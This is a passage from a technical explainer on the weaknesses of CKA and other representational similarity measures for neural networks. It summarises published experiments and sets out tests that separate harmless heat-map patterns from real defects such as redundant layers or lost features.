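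Many transformers normalise each input's activations before the next calculation. In these models, normalising after a large shift along v would shrink the rest of the vector, so the shift would still have some effect on later layers even if their weights were at right angles to v.

Suppose layer X in the earlier four-picture example has a third neuron that is zero for every picture and has no outgoing weight. In the copy, this neuron has a very large value for the two drawings. The copy still distinguishes cats from trucks and photographs from drawings as well as the original does, but CKA between the two approaches 0.11. If the neuron instead has a large value for the two trucks, CKA approaches 0.99, because most of layer X's variance already separates cats from trucks and the new component has nearly the same pattern. A large shift therefore lowers CKA substantially only if it separates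 inputs that the original representation did not already place far apart.

Davari and colleagues state a corollary for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier separates S from the other inputs by checking whether w·x is above some threshold. If v is at right angles to w, the shift doesn't change w·x for any input. The same classifier therefore still separates the two groups with the same margins, the gaps between the boundary and the nearest inputs on each side. The formula for CKA still applies, so two representations can have a very low CKA even though one classifier works equally well on both.

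### Testing shifts on artificial data and a trained network

To see how quickly CKA falls, Davari and colleagues generated 10,000 random points in a 1,000-dimensional cube and another 10,000 in a neighbouring cube. They moved the second cube away in a random direction. Distances within each cube did not change, and the two groups remained separate. Linear CKA between the original and shifted arrangements soon fell below 0.2, which fits the formula's limit of about 0.11 for these data.

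CKA with an RBF kernel fell in much the same way when the kernel's width was the median distance between points or half that distance. At 0.2 times the median, the shift did not change the score, because a kernel that narrow compares only close neighbours. But in the tests by Kornblith and colleagues, such a narrow kernel was worse at matching corresponding layers.

The researchers then recorded the last hidden layer of a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 training images. They fitted linear boundaries between the classes, which classified about 91% of the images correctly, and moved the representations of all images in one class in a direction that did not cross any of these boundaries. CKA with the original representation quickly dropped to near zero, while the same boundaries still classified more than 90% correctly. Moving the representation of a single image could also lower CKA drastically,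 but it had to move much further.

In these tests, the researchers edited recorded activations by hand. A network would need certain weights to produce the shifted activations itself, and the tests do not show that training would lead to those weights.

### Training a network to produce a chosen heat map

In the next experiment, Davari and colleagues changed the weights themselves. They took a trained network and trained it further to match a target CKA heat map while reproducing its original outputs. After each step, they checked accuracy on a validation set. If accuracy had fallen by more than a set amount, they made the heat map count for less in the training objective. Otherwise, they made it count for more.

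The experiments used three targets on a small CNN and an image Transformer, both trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy, and the RBF widths are multiples of the median distance.

| Network and kernel | Original | First and last layers similar | All layers similar | All layers dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, linear | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| CNN, RBF, width 0.8 | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
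| CNN, RBF, width 0.4 | 85.9% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| Image Transformer | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

Making layers more similar lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, or six more errors per 1,000 images. Making them all dissimilar lowered it about as little for the CNN with linear CKA, but by 3.5 points for the Transformer and by up to 4.2 points for the CNN with an RBF kernel. The CKA map can therefore change a lot with little loss of accuracy, but not without limit.

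The researchers also chose targets that no normal network would produce, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The CNN's heat maps came to resemble these pictures closely, while its accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%.

Two networks with similar accuracy can still behave differently, because they may misclassify different images. Davari and colleagues also tested the CNNs on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures. The original averaged 66.0% accuracy on these, and the three versions trained for the first set of targets averaged 65.5% to 66.0%. The researchers did not report how often each version agreed with the original on individual images.

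For the CNN whose layers had all become similar, a plot of the last hidden layer helps explain how training changed the CKA map. Part of one class had moved far away from the other images. The training objective did not specify any shift, yet optimisation produced something close to the transformation in the theorem.

### What a heat map can prove

The CNN with similar layers was almost as accurate as the original, and a small displaced group of images may explain much of the similarity. A bright heat map alone therefore doesn't show that layers are redundant, which is why diagnosing excess depth in the 66-layer network also required the probe results.

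A normal map is weak evidence of health for the same reason. Davari and colleagues took ResNet-34 networks with two, four and five times the standard width and trained them to reproduce the heat map of a standard-width network. The patterns typical of wide networks disappeared:

| Width | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| 4 times | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| 5 times | 93.7% | 93.2% |

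The researchers did not use probes or delete layers to test whether the wide networks had begun to use their layers differently, so any redundancy could have remained after the map stopped showing it.

This matters most when someone else supplies the network. Changing the maps of the wide ResNets took 15 epochs, while the original training took 100, so a supplier could make a suspicious map look normal with modest extra training. Computing the map on different images might not reveal the change, because the altered networks' maps also resembled the standard-width network's on microscope images of tissue, even though all the training used CIFAR-10. Recomputing the map without the inputs that have the largest activations would be a better check, at least for alterations that work by displacing a few inputs.

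Klabunde and colleagues argue that if two networks behave very differently, some measure of their representations should differ too, but that a difference in representations does not imply a difference in behaviour.

Training against CKA can also change more than the score. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained groups of image classifiers, one network at a time, and penalised each new network for high CKA with an earlier one so that the networks would learn different features. A linear probe on each group's combined features reached 35.7% accuracy on another dataset, CIFAR-100, compared with 29.8% for groups of networks that differed only in their seeds. The lower similarity therefore came with features that were more useful in combination.

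The same penalty did not help language models. On text unlike their training data, the penalised groups had a loss of 7.69, compared with 7.68 for ordinary groups, and several variations of the method did no better. Yunis suggests that the models may have lowered CKA in a trivial way, such as by moving information between tokens. So a change in CKA can come with a real change in what networks learn, or with almost no change in how well they perform.

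### Whether ordinary training causes the problem

Davari and colleagues recommend particular caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with models downloaded from public collections. Their experiments may be less relevant when nobody has deliberately manipulated the heat map, since networks are not normally trained to draw a carrot on it. They also accept that some of the transformations they studied may not occur in many applications.

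There is also a theoretical reason to expect fewer such shifts in ordinary networks. Moving inputs far away in a direction that the next layer ignores makes the activations larger without improving the answers. Braun and colleagues point out that gradient descent often seems to favour solutions with small weights or activations, even when the training objective does not penalise large ones. In their two-layer linear networks, solutions that minimise either one differ only by rotations and reflections, which do not affect CKA.

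Yamins and Nayebi argue that the choice of similarity measure matters little for networks that solve a sufficiently hard task using no more neurons than they need. If so, disagreements between CKA and other measures should matter less as tasks get harder.

But large outliers do occur without any manipulation, mostly in networks that are not minimal. For example, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* found that blue or white images were outliers in large ResNets after standard training. The outlier images differ between seeds, so two equally accurate networks can have a very low CKA with each other.

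The massive activations of language models look even more like the shift in the theorem. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that these activations stay in the same few channels from the early layers through the middle and fade in the last layers. In effect, a small group of tokens moves far in nearly the same direction and later moves back.

In a heat map computed with tokens as rows, the theorem predicts low similarity between a layer with these outliers and one without them, even if the other tokens have hardly changed. The sharp edges of a bright square may therefore mark the layers where the outliers appear and disappear, rather than a change in how the model processes most of the text.

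The theorem's shift does not affect the output, but removing the outliers, or largest activations, from a trained language model can make its performance collapse. These models show that ordinary training can let a few inputs dominate CKA, but not that later layers ignore those inputs. The ResNets are better evidence that CKA can change greatly while accuracy stays the same.

Some researchers now routinely correct for outliers. *How Perturbations Propagate* removes high-variance channels, citing Davari and colleagues as the reason. But it chooses those channels using only the clean text, so a channel that became extreme only in the altered text would remain. A shift spread over hundreds of channels would also remain, because no single channel would have an unusual variance. Checking the largest principal components of both representations would catch either case.

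### Symmetries in the chosen inputs

CKA can also differ between equivalent networks that have no outliers. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies inputs with a symmetry, such as pictures of one object at every possible angle. Rotating every picture by the same amount produces the same collection. If no angle is special for the task, a network can arrange its neurons around the circle of angles from any starting point and perform equally well.

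Their simplest example has four neurons that respond to a direction. Each responds most strongly to its preferred direction, less strongly to nearby directions and not at all to those more than 90 degrees away. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and φ is the angle by which the whole set is turned. For any φ, a linear readout can recover the direction perfectly from the four activations, provided its weights turn with the neurons.

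The similarities between inputs still depend on φ. Take four test inputs pointing north, east, south and west. When φ is zero, each input activates only one neuron, and the dot product between any two inputs is zero. When φ is 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally and shares one of them with each neighbour. In general, the dot product between neighbours is

sin φ × cos φ,

which rises from 0 to 0.5. Turning the preferred directions does not rotate the activations as a whole, because the ReLU silences different neurons for each input. CKA therefore changes, even though it is unaffected by true rotations of the activations.

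CKA between the two codes is about 0.82 for these four inputs and about 0.94 for inputs spread evenly around the whole circle. So the choice of test inputs can exaggerate the difference between two codes that contain the same information, and a different choice could hide it.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then looked for the effect in 1,000 autoencoders they had trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer. The inputs were 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. The hidden neurons learned to respond to different ranges of angles, roughly covering the circle, and each network had its own starting angle. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their starting angles grew (correlation −0.91). The starting angle had no clear relationship with reconstruction error (correlation 0.03). All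 of these networks came from ordinary training, which answers the objection that CKA changes independently of performance only when someone manipulates the network.

More neurons can reduce the effect. In the idealised model, if each neuron still responds to half of the circle, the similarity between two suitably spaced inputs varies by 0.5 with four neurons and by only about 0.025 with 16. But the neurons in a wide layer do not always act independently. In some training runs with 15 neurons, gradient descent pulled them into four groups, and the neurons within each group had nearly the same preferred direction. In others, a penalty on activity silenced all but four. The similarities then depended on φ again.

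It is less clear how much this matters for large image models. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth fed rotated versions of an image to three pre-trained models, including ResNet-18 and DINOv2, and found that CKA changed when they shifted the starting angle. They present this only as proof that the effect can occur, because recognising objects in photographs may depend on the objects' orientation. If a task does depend on orientation, two codes with different starting angles are no longer equivalent, and a difference in CKA between them may be meaningful.

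Making the score unaffected by the symmetry would require comparing the codes at every possible relative rotation, or using some other knowledge of how the inputs are related. This is feasible for a set of deliberately rotated pictures, but nobody has a full list of the symmetries in an ordinary photograph collection, and the researchers know of no general correction.

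## Defects that leave the score unchanged

Linear CKA weights high-variance components so heavily that a layer can lose information essential to a task and still score almost 1 against the original. A harmless difference can also produce a low score.

### Deleting the pattern that identifies the class

Suppose a layer's representation of a set of photographs has two principal components. One separates bright photographs from dark ones and has a Gram eigenvalue of 100. The other separates cats from trucks and has an eigenvalue of 1. Half of the photographs in each class are bright, so brightness does not help predict the class.

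A linear probe on this layer can still identify the class perfectly. The cat-truck pattern is only a tenth as large as the brightness pattern in the activations, but the probe can compensate with a larger weight. Deleting the cat-truck component reduces the probe to guessing. By the eigenvalue form of CKA, the score between the original layer and the damaged copy is

(100 × 100) / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995.

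If the deleted component's eigenvalue is r times that of the remaining brightness component, CKA is 1/√(1 + r²). Even deleting a component with a third of the brightness component's variance would leave CKA at about 0.95.

In a classifier that depends on this layer, the same deletion would reduce held-out accuracy to 50%, so accuracy would detect the damage that CKA did not. Both can fail to detect it if the deleted component matters only for a task or kind of input missing from the test set.

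Someone comparing a layer with an edited copy of itself could treat even a score of 0.99995 as a real drop from 1, because nothing else differs between the two. But two networks trained from different seeds normally score well below 1 even when both are healthy, and that variation would hide a drop of 0.00005.

### How much CKA fails to register

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) used the variation between seeds as a threshold for detecting damage. They wanted a similarity measure to be both sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and specific, meaning unaffected by changes that do not.

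Ding and colleagues compared linear CKA with two other measures. Projection-weighted canonical correlation (PWCCA) is an average of the correlations found by CCA, with more weight on those that account for more of a layer's activations. Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences that remain after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. They scaled each representation to the same total size beforehand, so this distance ranges from 0 to 2.

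The specificity test used BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons. The researchers took five pairs of models trained from different seeds and compared each layer with every layer of both models. By PWCCA, the seventh layers of two models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did much better, with the two seventh layers closer to each other than to the fourth or tenth layer. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

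For the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest. They also trained linear probes to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They counted the damage as detected once a measure's distance between the damaged and original layers exceeded its usual distance between seeds. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, where probe accuracy started at 80% and guessing would give 50%.

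| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected a change, only about 23 of the 768 components remained, and the probe had lost more than half its advantage over guessing. Deleting the smallest components first keeps CKA highest, so other kinds of damage may be easier to detect. But the test shows that the problem in the two-component example also occurs in a real language model.

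PWCCA detected the damage earliest, but its poor specificity limits its use as a replacement. PWCCA distances between two separately trained networks would be large even if neither had a defect.

Ding and colleagues explain the different results by considering two representations with the same components but different strengths. In that case, Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences between the components' singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues. CKA multiplies the eigenvalues themselves, so the largest ones have much more influence. CCA doesn't depend on strength, so its score would stay perfect even if the cat-truck pattern shrank to a millionth of its size.

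In the two-component example, the deletion changes the scaled singular values from 0.995 and 0.0995 to 1 and 0. The Procrustes distance is therefore about 0.0099, or 0.5% of its maximum, while CKA falls by 0.005% of its range. Procrustes distance is about 100 times more responsive here, but the change is still small enough to overlook.

### Comparing similarity with behaviour

A fixed threshold treats all variation between seeds as harmless, although some seeds produce networks with real weaknesses. Ding and colleagues therefore also tested whether larger distances went with larger differences in behaviour:

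1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as layer or seed.
2. Take the one with the best accuracy on a chosen test as the reference.
3. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Rank the representations by each quantity and calculate the correlation between the rankings.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ordered the representations exactly as their behaviour did. These are the results for language models:

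| What varied | Behaviour tested | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Seed and layer | Question-answering probe | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| All training seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
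| All training seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

CKA tracked differences between layers best of the three, which fits its success at matching layers in earlier tests. It did worst when the researchers deleted components.

The HANS result is the most relevant to networks with equal accuracy. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues, such as shared words, when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the same BERT model with different seeds. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

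Ding and colleagues computed the distances using only ordinary sentences, yet all three measures partly tracked accuracy on HANS. Activations on familiar inputs can therefore contain evidence of a weakness that appears only on unfamiliar ones. CKA's correlation with HANS accuracy was 0.658 at the seventh layer but only 0.192 at the last, where PWCCA's was 0.574.

This method could not have found the weak models without HANS, because the researchers needed the HANS results to choose the best model as the reference. With an arbitrary reference, a large distance would show that a model was different but not whether it was better or worse.

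The correlations were much weaker for image classifiers. Across 100 ResNet-14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, the average correlation with accuracy on corrupted images was 0.057 for CKA and 0.060 for Procrustes distance. None of the measures correlated well with accuracy on the antonym and number tests either. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these experiments for a measure to detect the differences.

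### Why useful features can have little variance

CKA can miss an important loss because networks often don't give the most variance to the features they need most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones to output both the value of one particular entry (the easy task) and whether the sum of four other entries was odd (the hard task).

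*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that learned to answer two questions, one easy and one hard, perfectly on held-out lists. In the last hidden layer, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. If each answer occupied a single principal component, deleting the hard answer's component would leave a CKA of at least 0.995 with the original representation.

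The researchers tested this loss of information by keeping only the largest components. One network still answered the easy question perfectly with two components, but its accuracy on the hard question stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

The network used the low-variance direction to answer the hard question. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along it, they could reverse every answer to the hard question without changing any answer to the easy one. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller shift than reversing the easy ones. A small disturbance in a direction that barely affects CKA can therefore reverse all of the network's answers to a question.

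The imbalance also affected comparisons between networks made with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a close relative of CKA from neuroscience. Networks that answered both questions looked very similar to networks that answered only the easy one, and very different from those that answered only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard question did not look especially similar even to one another, although they all computed the same thing.

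These experiments did not use CKA, but CKA should have the same problem. The bias might be stronger or weaker in CKA, because the usual versions of CKA and representational similarity analysis give different numbers (Williams, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, 2025).

Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy features sooner, and features learned sooner tend to end up with more variance. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The imbalance also arises because a network can compute a hard feature through several different intermediate steps. The feature's variance then spreads over more directions, which can differ between networks.

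It is hard to predict which features CKA will miss, because the feature that is easiest to learn does not always account for the most variance in a network's representations. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour, the easiest to learn, accounted for the most variance in plain CNNs, while shape, which took the longest to learn, accounted for the most in ResNets.

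Giving every component equal weight would create a different problem. The networks that answered two yes-or-no questions needed at most two dimensions of the last hidden layer, and variation in the other dimensions did not affect their answers. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a measure that ignored variance would count this noise as much as the useful signal.

### Networks that memorise

CKA can also be high between networks that learned very different things. Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a nine-layer CNN: one trained on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, one trained on the same images with random labels that it could only memorise, and one left untrained with random weights.

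In the early layers, the normally trained network had relatively high CKA with both of the others, whether or not the networks started from the same seed. But their filters looked very different, and linear probes showed that the early layers were not equally useful for classifying the images.

Held-out accuracy would expose the two defective networks, even though CKA in the early layers does not. Random labels contain no rule that applies to new images, so the memorising network should get about 10% right on ten classes, as should the untrained one.

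The scores are probably high because early layers preserve much of the similarity between the input images. Multiplying the inputs X by random weights W gives XW, whose Gram matrix is XWWᵀXᵀ. With enough independent random weights, WWᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so this Gram matrix is close to a multiple of XXᵀ. An untrained layer can therefore have a high CKA with its input and with any other layer that preserves the same similarities.

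A high score in an early layer is evidence of shared learning only if it clearly exceeds the score with an untrained network, as it did in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments.

*Insights on Representational Similarity in Neural Networks with Canonical Correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) found that memorising networks differ more across seeds than networks that generalise. This suggests that similarity can help identify memorisation, which seems to conflict with the high scores Davari and colleagues found.

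The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Morcos and colleagues compared memorising networks with each other, and did the same for generalising networks. Davari and colleagues compared a generalising network with a memorising one, and emphasised the early layers. Two memorising networks could each resemble a normal network along the main directions, which come from the images, yet differ from each other along the smaller directions.

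The choice of measure may also matter. Morcos and colleagues introduced PWCCA, which is more sensitive than CKA to differences in low-variance components. But PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed would raise the distances for both memorising and generalising networks, so it alone does not explain why the memorising networks differed more. Using their finding as a diagnostic would require several networks trained on the same labels from different seeds. Measuring the early-layer CKA between a single network and a healthy one would not be enough.

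### Shared categories can dominate the score

The choice of inputs can also hide differences. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that CKA combines agreement about categories with agreement about individual inputs, and that agreement about categories dominates when the inputs cover many categories. Any two competent classifiers separate dogs from cars, so they can have a high CKA even if they arrange the dogs in unrelated ways.

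Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* gives the mathematics. Write a representation as X = M + W. Each row of M is the average activation vector for that input's category, and W contains each input's deviation from the average. The centred Gram matrix is

H(MMᵀ + MWᵀ + WMᵀ + WWᵀ)H,

where H is the centring matrix. If the categories are far apart, the term with MMᵀ dominates. If all the inputs belong to one category, every row of M is the same. Centring then removes M completely and leaves HWWᵀH, which depends only on differences within the category.

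In the earlier example with 51 components, two layers scored 0.98 although they shared only the largest one. If that component separates dogs from cars and the other 50 describe differences between individual pictures, using only pictures of dogs would remove the shared component, and CKA would fall from 0.98 to zero.

In 2026, Re-Align, a workshop on comparing representations, ran a challenge in which entrants chose 1,000 images to minimize the average CKA across about 141 image models. The winning entry used only images of dogs and their wild relatives, and lowered the average to about 0.45.

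This result does not isolate the effect of using one category, because the entrants started with 6,250 pictures and ran a long search for the combination with the lowest CKA on 25 of the models. A random sample of dog pictures might have given a higher score. Comparing that sample with a random sample from many categories would show how much of the drop came from the restriction alone.

When Kornblith and colleagues checked within each CIFAR-10 class, they found that categories do not always account for a high score. Their networks were much more alike than the models in the challenge, which included CNNs, image Transformers and models trained on both images and text. Networks of similar design may agree about individual images as well as categories.

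A high CKA on varied inputs is weak evidence that a compressed or fine-tuned model has kept its finer distinctions. Suppose a new version of a model can no longer tell dog breeds apart. This is a defect for someone who uses the model to identify breeds, but its accuracy on broad categories could stay the same and its CKA with the original could stay high. Computing CKA on dogs alone would give the lost distinctions more influence on the score. A low score on dogs would need another test to confirm that the model had lost those distinctions.

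Entrants in the challenge also had to find the 20 models with the highest average CKA. According to Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, the winners' search selected mostly small CNNs, although they had expected image Transformers to be the most alike. The selected models' CKA averaged 0.759 on the challenge's images, compared with 0.556 for the baseline entry.

The winners suggest that small models have too little capacity to develop distinctive representations, so they rely on the categories that any classifier must learn. If so, high similarity among models can reflect their limitations. But the winners did not test this explanation, and the chosen set also included VGG-11, which has far more parameters than most small CNNs. Kornblith and colleagues found the opposite within a single architecture, where wider networks were more similar across seeds.

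Similarity between two models on one dataset may not carry over to another. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) found that the training objective strongly affects how consistent this similarity is across datasets.

CKA measures overall similarity, so it can also miss growing agreement between models about which inputs are close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues compared video models with language models and corrected the scores for chance. As the models grew, overall similarity showed no systematic trend, but agreement about neighbours increased once the representations were good enough.

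## Confirming a suspected defect

Both high and low CKA scores can have harmless causes, so an odd heat map needs further tests to rule out those causes one at a time. It helps to write down beforehand what would count as a defect, for example that removing several consecutive layers lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Otherwise, someone who examines enough layers with enough measures will find something unusual in any network.

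### Six steps from a pattern to a diagnosis

1. Repeat the map. Compute debiased CKA on two separate halves of the inputs, for several seeds and for an untrained network of the same design. If the pattern recurs across halves and seeds, it is not an accident of the sample or the training run. If the untrained network lacks it, the architecture alone does not explain it.
2. Recompute the map without the inputs that lie furthest along the first principal component, then without the component itself. As a control, remove the same number of inputs at random. A pattern that survives does not depend on a few extreme inputs or one dominant direction.
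3. Compare the same layers using a measure with different sensitivities, such as the overlap between each input's nearest neighbours. If it shows the same pattern, CKA's weighting of high-variance directions is not the only cause.
4. Train a linear probe on each layer, both for the main task and for any finer distinction that matters. If probe accuracy rises across a run of layers, those layers are not idle, however high their CKA.
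5. Delete the suspected layers without retraining and measure accuracy. Then delete the same number of layers elsewhere for comparison. If accuracy holds, the rest of the network does not depend on the deleted layers for this task, even for something the probes did not test.
6. Test the network's answers on inputs that should expose the defect, such as photographs with altered backgrounds. If a large enough sample of suitable inputs produces no change in behaviour, the internal difference probably has no practical effect of the suspected kind.

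A large drop in accuracy at step 5 is harder to interpret. The next layer may fail only because its inputs now have a scale or orientation it wasn't trained on, especially in a network without residual connections. In that case, replacing the deleted layers with a single trained linear map is a fairer test.

Retraining a large language model with extra seeds is rarely affordable. Other models from the same family are a weaker substitute because they usually differ in size or training data as well as seed.

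### An invented example

A hypothetical 60-layer residual network sorts photographs of machine parts into 20 types with 94.0% accuracy on 10,000 test photographs. Its heat map has a bright square covering layers 31 to 50. The developer suspects that these 20 layers are unnecessary and will call them a defect if deleting them lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The square appears on both halves of the test set and for all five seeds. The average CKA inside it is 0.97, compared with 0.74 for the same layers of an untrained network, so the architecture explains only part of the similarity.

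Removing the 100 photographs that lie furthest along the first component shrinks the square to layers 41 to 50. Removing 100 random photographs leaves it unchanged. The remaining tests also separate the two halves of the original square:

| Invented result | Layers 31 to 40 | Layers 41 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| CKA between first and last layer, all photographs | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| The same without the 100 extreme photographs | 0.62 | 0.95 |
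| Share of nearest neighbours in common | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Probe accuracy, first layer to last | 81.5% to 93.4% | 93.4% to 93.6% |
| Network accuracy after deleting these layers | 68.0% | 93.8% |

Layers 41 to 50 meet the criterion, because deleting them lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. Layers 31 to 40 do not, although their original CKA was almost as high. Pruning based on the first heat map would have removed these ten layers too, even though the network needs them.

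The 100 extreme photographs all show parts under yellow light. To test whether the lighting affects the answers, the developer tints 2,000 other test photographs yellow, which changes 8 answers. An equally strong blue tint changes 10. Yellow light therefore has no special effect on classification, although it distorted the heat map. If the yellow tint had changed 180 answers, dependence on lighting would have been a more serious defect than the ten wasted layers.

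### Which test fits which pattern

The most informative test depends on the pattern that raised the suspicion:

| Pattern seen | Innocent explanations | Possible defect | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long run of layers with high CKA | Residual connections, extreme inputs, too few inputs for wide layers | Layers that add nothing | Correct the score, probe each layer, then delete layers |
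| A block that vanishes without a few inputs | Large activations that later layers ignore or need | Answers or image searches that depend on an incidental feature | Change only that feature and count how many results change |
| Low CKA between two seeds | Different extreme inputs, uneven stretching, narrow layers | One network learned a less reliable solution | Compare both networks' answers on shifted inputs |
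| Late layers more alike than in an equally accurate network | Different training-set sizes, inflated scores | Weaker resistance to attack, or faster forgetting | Attack both networks, or train both on a new task |
| Unlearned network far from the retrained models on the forget images | Scrambled features, an unrepresentative set of retrained models | Recoverable traces of the removed data | Compare relearning speed with several retrained models |
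| CKA close to 1 after compression or fine-tuning | The edit did no damage | Loss of a low-variance feature | Probe for that feature and test inputs that require it |

### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

At step 3, a second measure is most useful if it weights components or inputs differently from CKA. One candidate is orthogonal Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues found more sensitive than CKA to deleted components. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues gives a formula that avoids searching for the best rotation:

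d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

In the earlier example with 51 components, the layers shared only the largest, which carried half of the variance. With both layers scaled to a total squared length of 1, d² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, half its maximum, while CKA is 0.98. Procrustes distance is therefore a good check on a suspiciously high CKA score. But it still gives little weight to weak components, and a few huge activations can dominate the scaled representations.

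### Nearest-neighbour overlap

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of an input's k closest inputs in one layer that are also among its k closest in the other, averaged over all inputs. It does not depend directly on the variance of components.

Neighbour overlap can differ greatly from CKA in how it shows representations changing across a network's layers. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, ran 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes through ResNet-152. Overlap with the output layer, computed using 30 neighbours per photograph, stayed close to zero up to layer 142, then reached 0.35 at layer 151 and 0.73 at layer 152. Linear CKA with the output, computed on a smaller sample of 5,000 photographs, rose steadily from the early layers.

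The two results are compatible because the network sorts images into broad groups before it separates classes. By layer 97, the images had formed two main clusters, roughly animals and artefacts. Linear CKA responds to these broad divisions. Neighbour overlap stays low until each image's nearest neighbours are the ones it will have at the output, which are mostly images of the same class.

Neither curve alone shows which layers are useful. The first 142 layers had low overlap with the output but still changed the representation, replacing about half of each photograph's neighbours every 20 to 30 layers in the middle of the network. The steady rise in linear CKA does not show how much the last ten layers rearrange the images.

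Doimo and colleagues also found the abrupt change using a CKA score with a narrow enough RBF kernel, whose width they set to 0.2 times the average distance to the nearest neighbour. How abrupt the change is depends on the task and the network's design. It was smoother on CIFAR-10, and Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, reports a more gradual process in an image Transformer, where the clusters appear by the middle of the network.

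Comparing each image only with its nearest neighbours can also help to explain a block. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) reproduced block structure in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. When only each image's similarities to its nearest neighbours were kept, the block faded in the later layers. It disappeared there when every image was also given the same total weight. This suggests that distant or unusually influential images had produced much of the similarity, but only probes and deletion could show whether the layers were useful.

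Neighbour overlap can also miss changes in a representation. Suppose the inputs form well-separated clusters of 30, and the measure uses 29 neighbours. Each input's neighbours are then the rest of its cluster, so shuffling inputs within a cluster leaves the score at 1. Moving a whole cluster may also leave the score at 1, even if the cluster now lies next to an unrelated class.

### Outliers and the choice of distance

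Using neighbours does not guarantee protection from outliers. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* tests this by moving 2% of the points in random directions, by increasing amounts, in each of two datasets: 1,000 artificial points and an image Transformer's activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. CKA between the original and altered sets fell almost to zero.

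Neighbour overlap also fell almost to zero when the nearest neighbours were those with the largest dot product, as in many implementations, but it stayed near 1 with Euclidean distance. The dot product grows with the length of the activation vectors, so one outlier can become a neighbour of a large share of the inputs and displace their real neighbours. By Euclidean distance, the same outlier is far from all the other inputs. A neighbour score is therefore a useful check on outliers only if its distance measure is suitable, and even Euclidean distance is not guaranteed to work in every case.

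### Comparing the order of distances

The same paper proposes two measures that use only the order of distances, not their size. The Triplet Similarity Index takes three inputs and checks whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. The score is the share of triplets for which the result is the same in both representations. The Quadruplet Similarity Index compares the distance between one pair of inputs with the distance between another pair.

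If ties are rare, unrelated representations score about 0.5 on either index, regardless of the number of inputs or neurons. A triplet score of 0.8 means 80% of the comparisons agree. Sampling reduces the computation needed, because even for a very large dataset, about 18,400 random triplets estimate the full score to within 0.01 with 95% probability.

Both indices limit the effect of outliers for any choice of distance. If 2% of 1,000 inputs move, about 94% of triplets contain none of them, so the triplet score between the original and altered sets cannot fall below about 0.94. The same limit makes the triplet score a poor detector of rare defects, because completely scrambling a network's representation of 1% of the inputs could lower the score by only about 0.03.

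The triplet index can also miss a change of scale within a cluster. If four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002, and the last one moves to 1,001, each point's neighbours stay in the same order, so the triplet score is still 1. The quadruplet score falls to one third because two of the three comparisons between separate pairs become ties.

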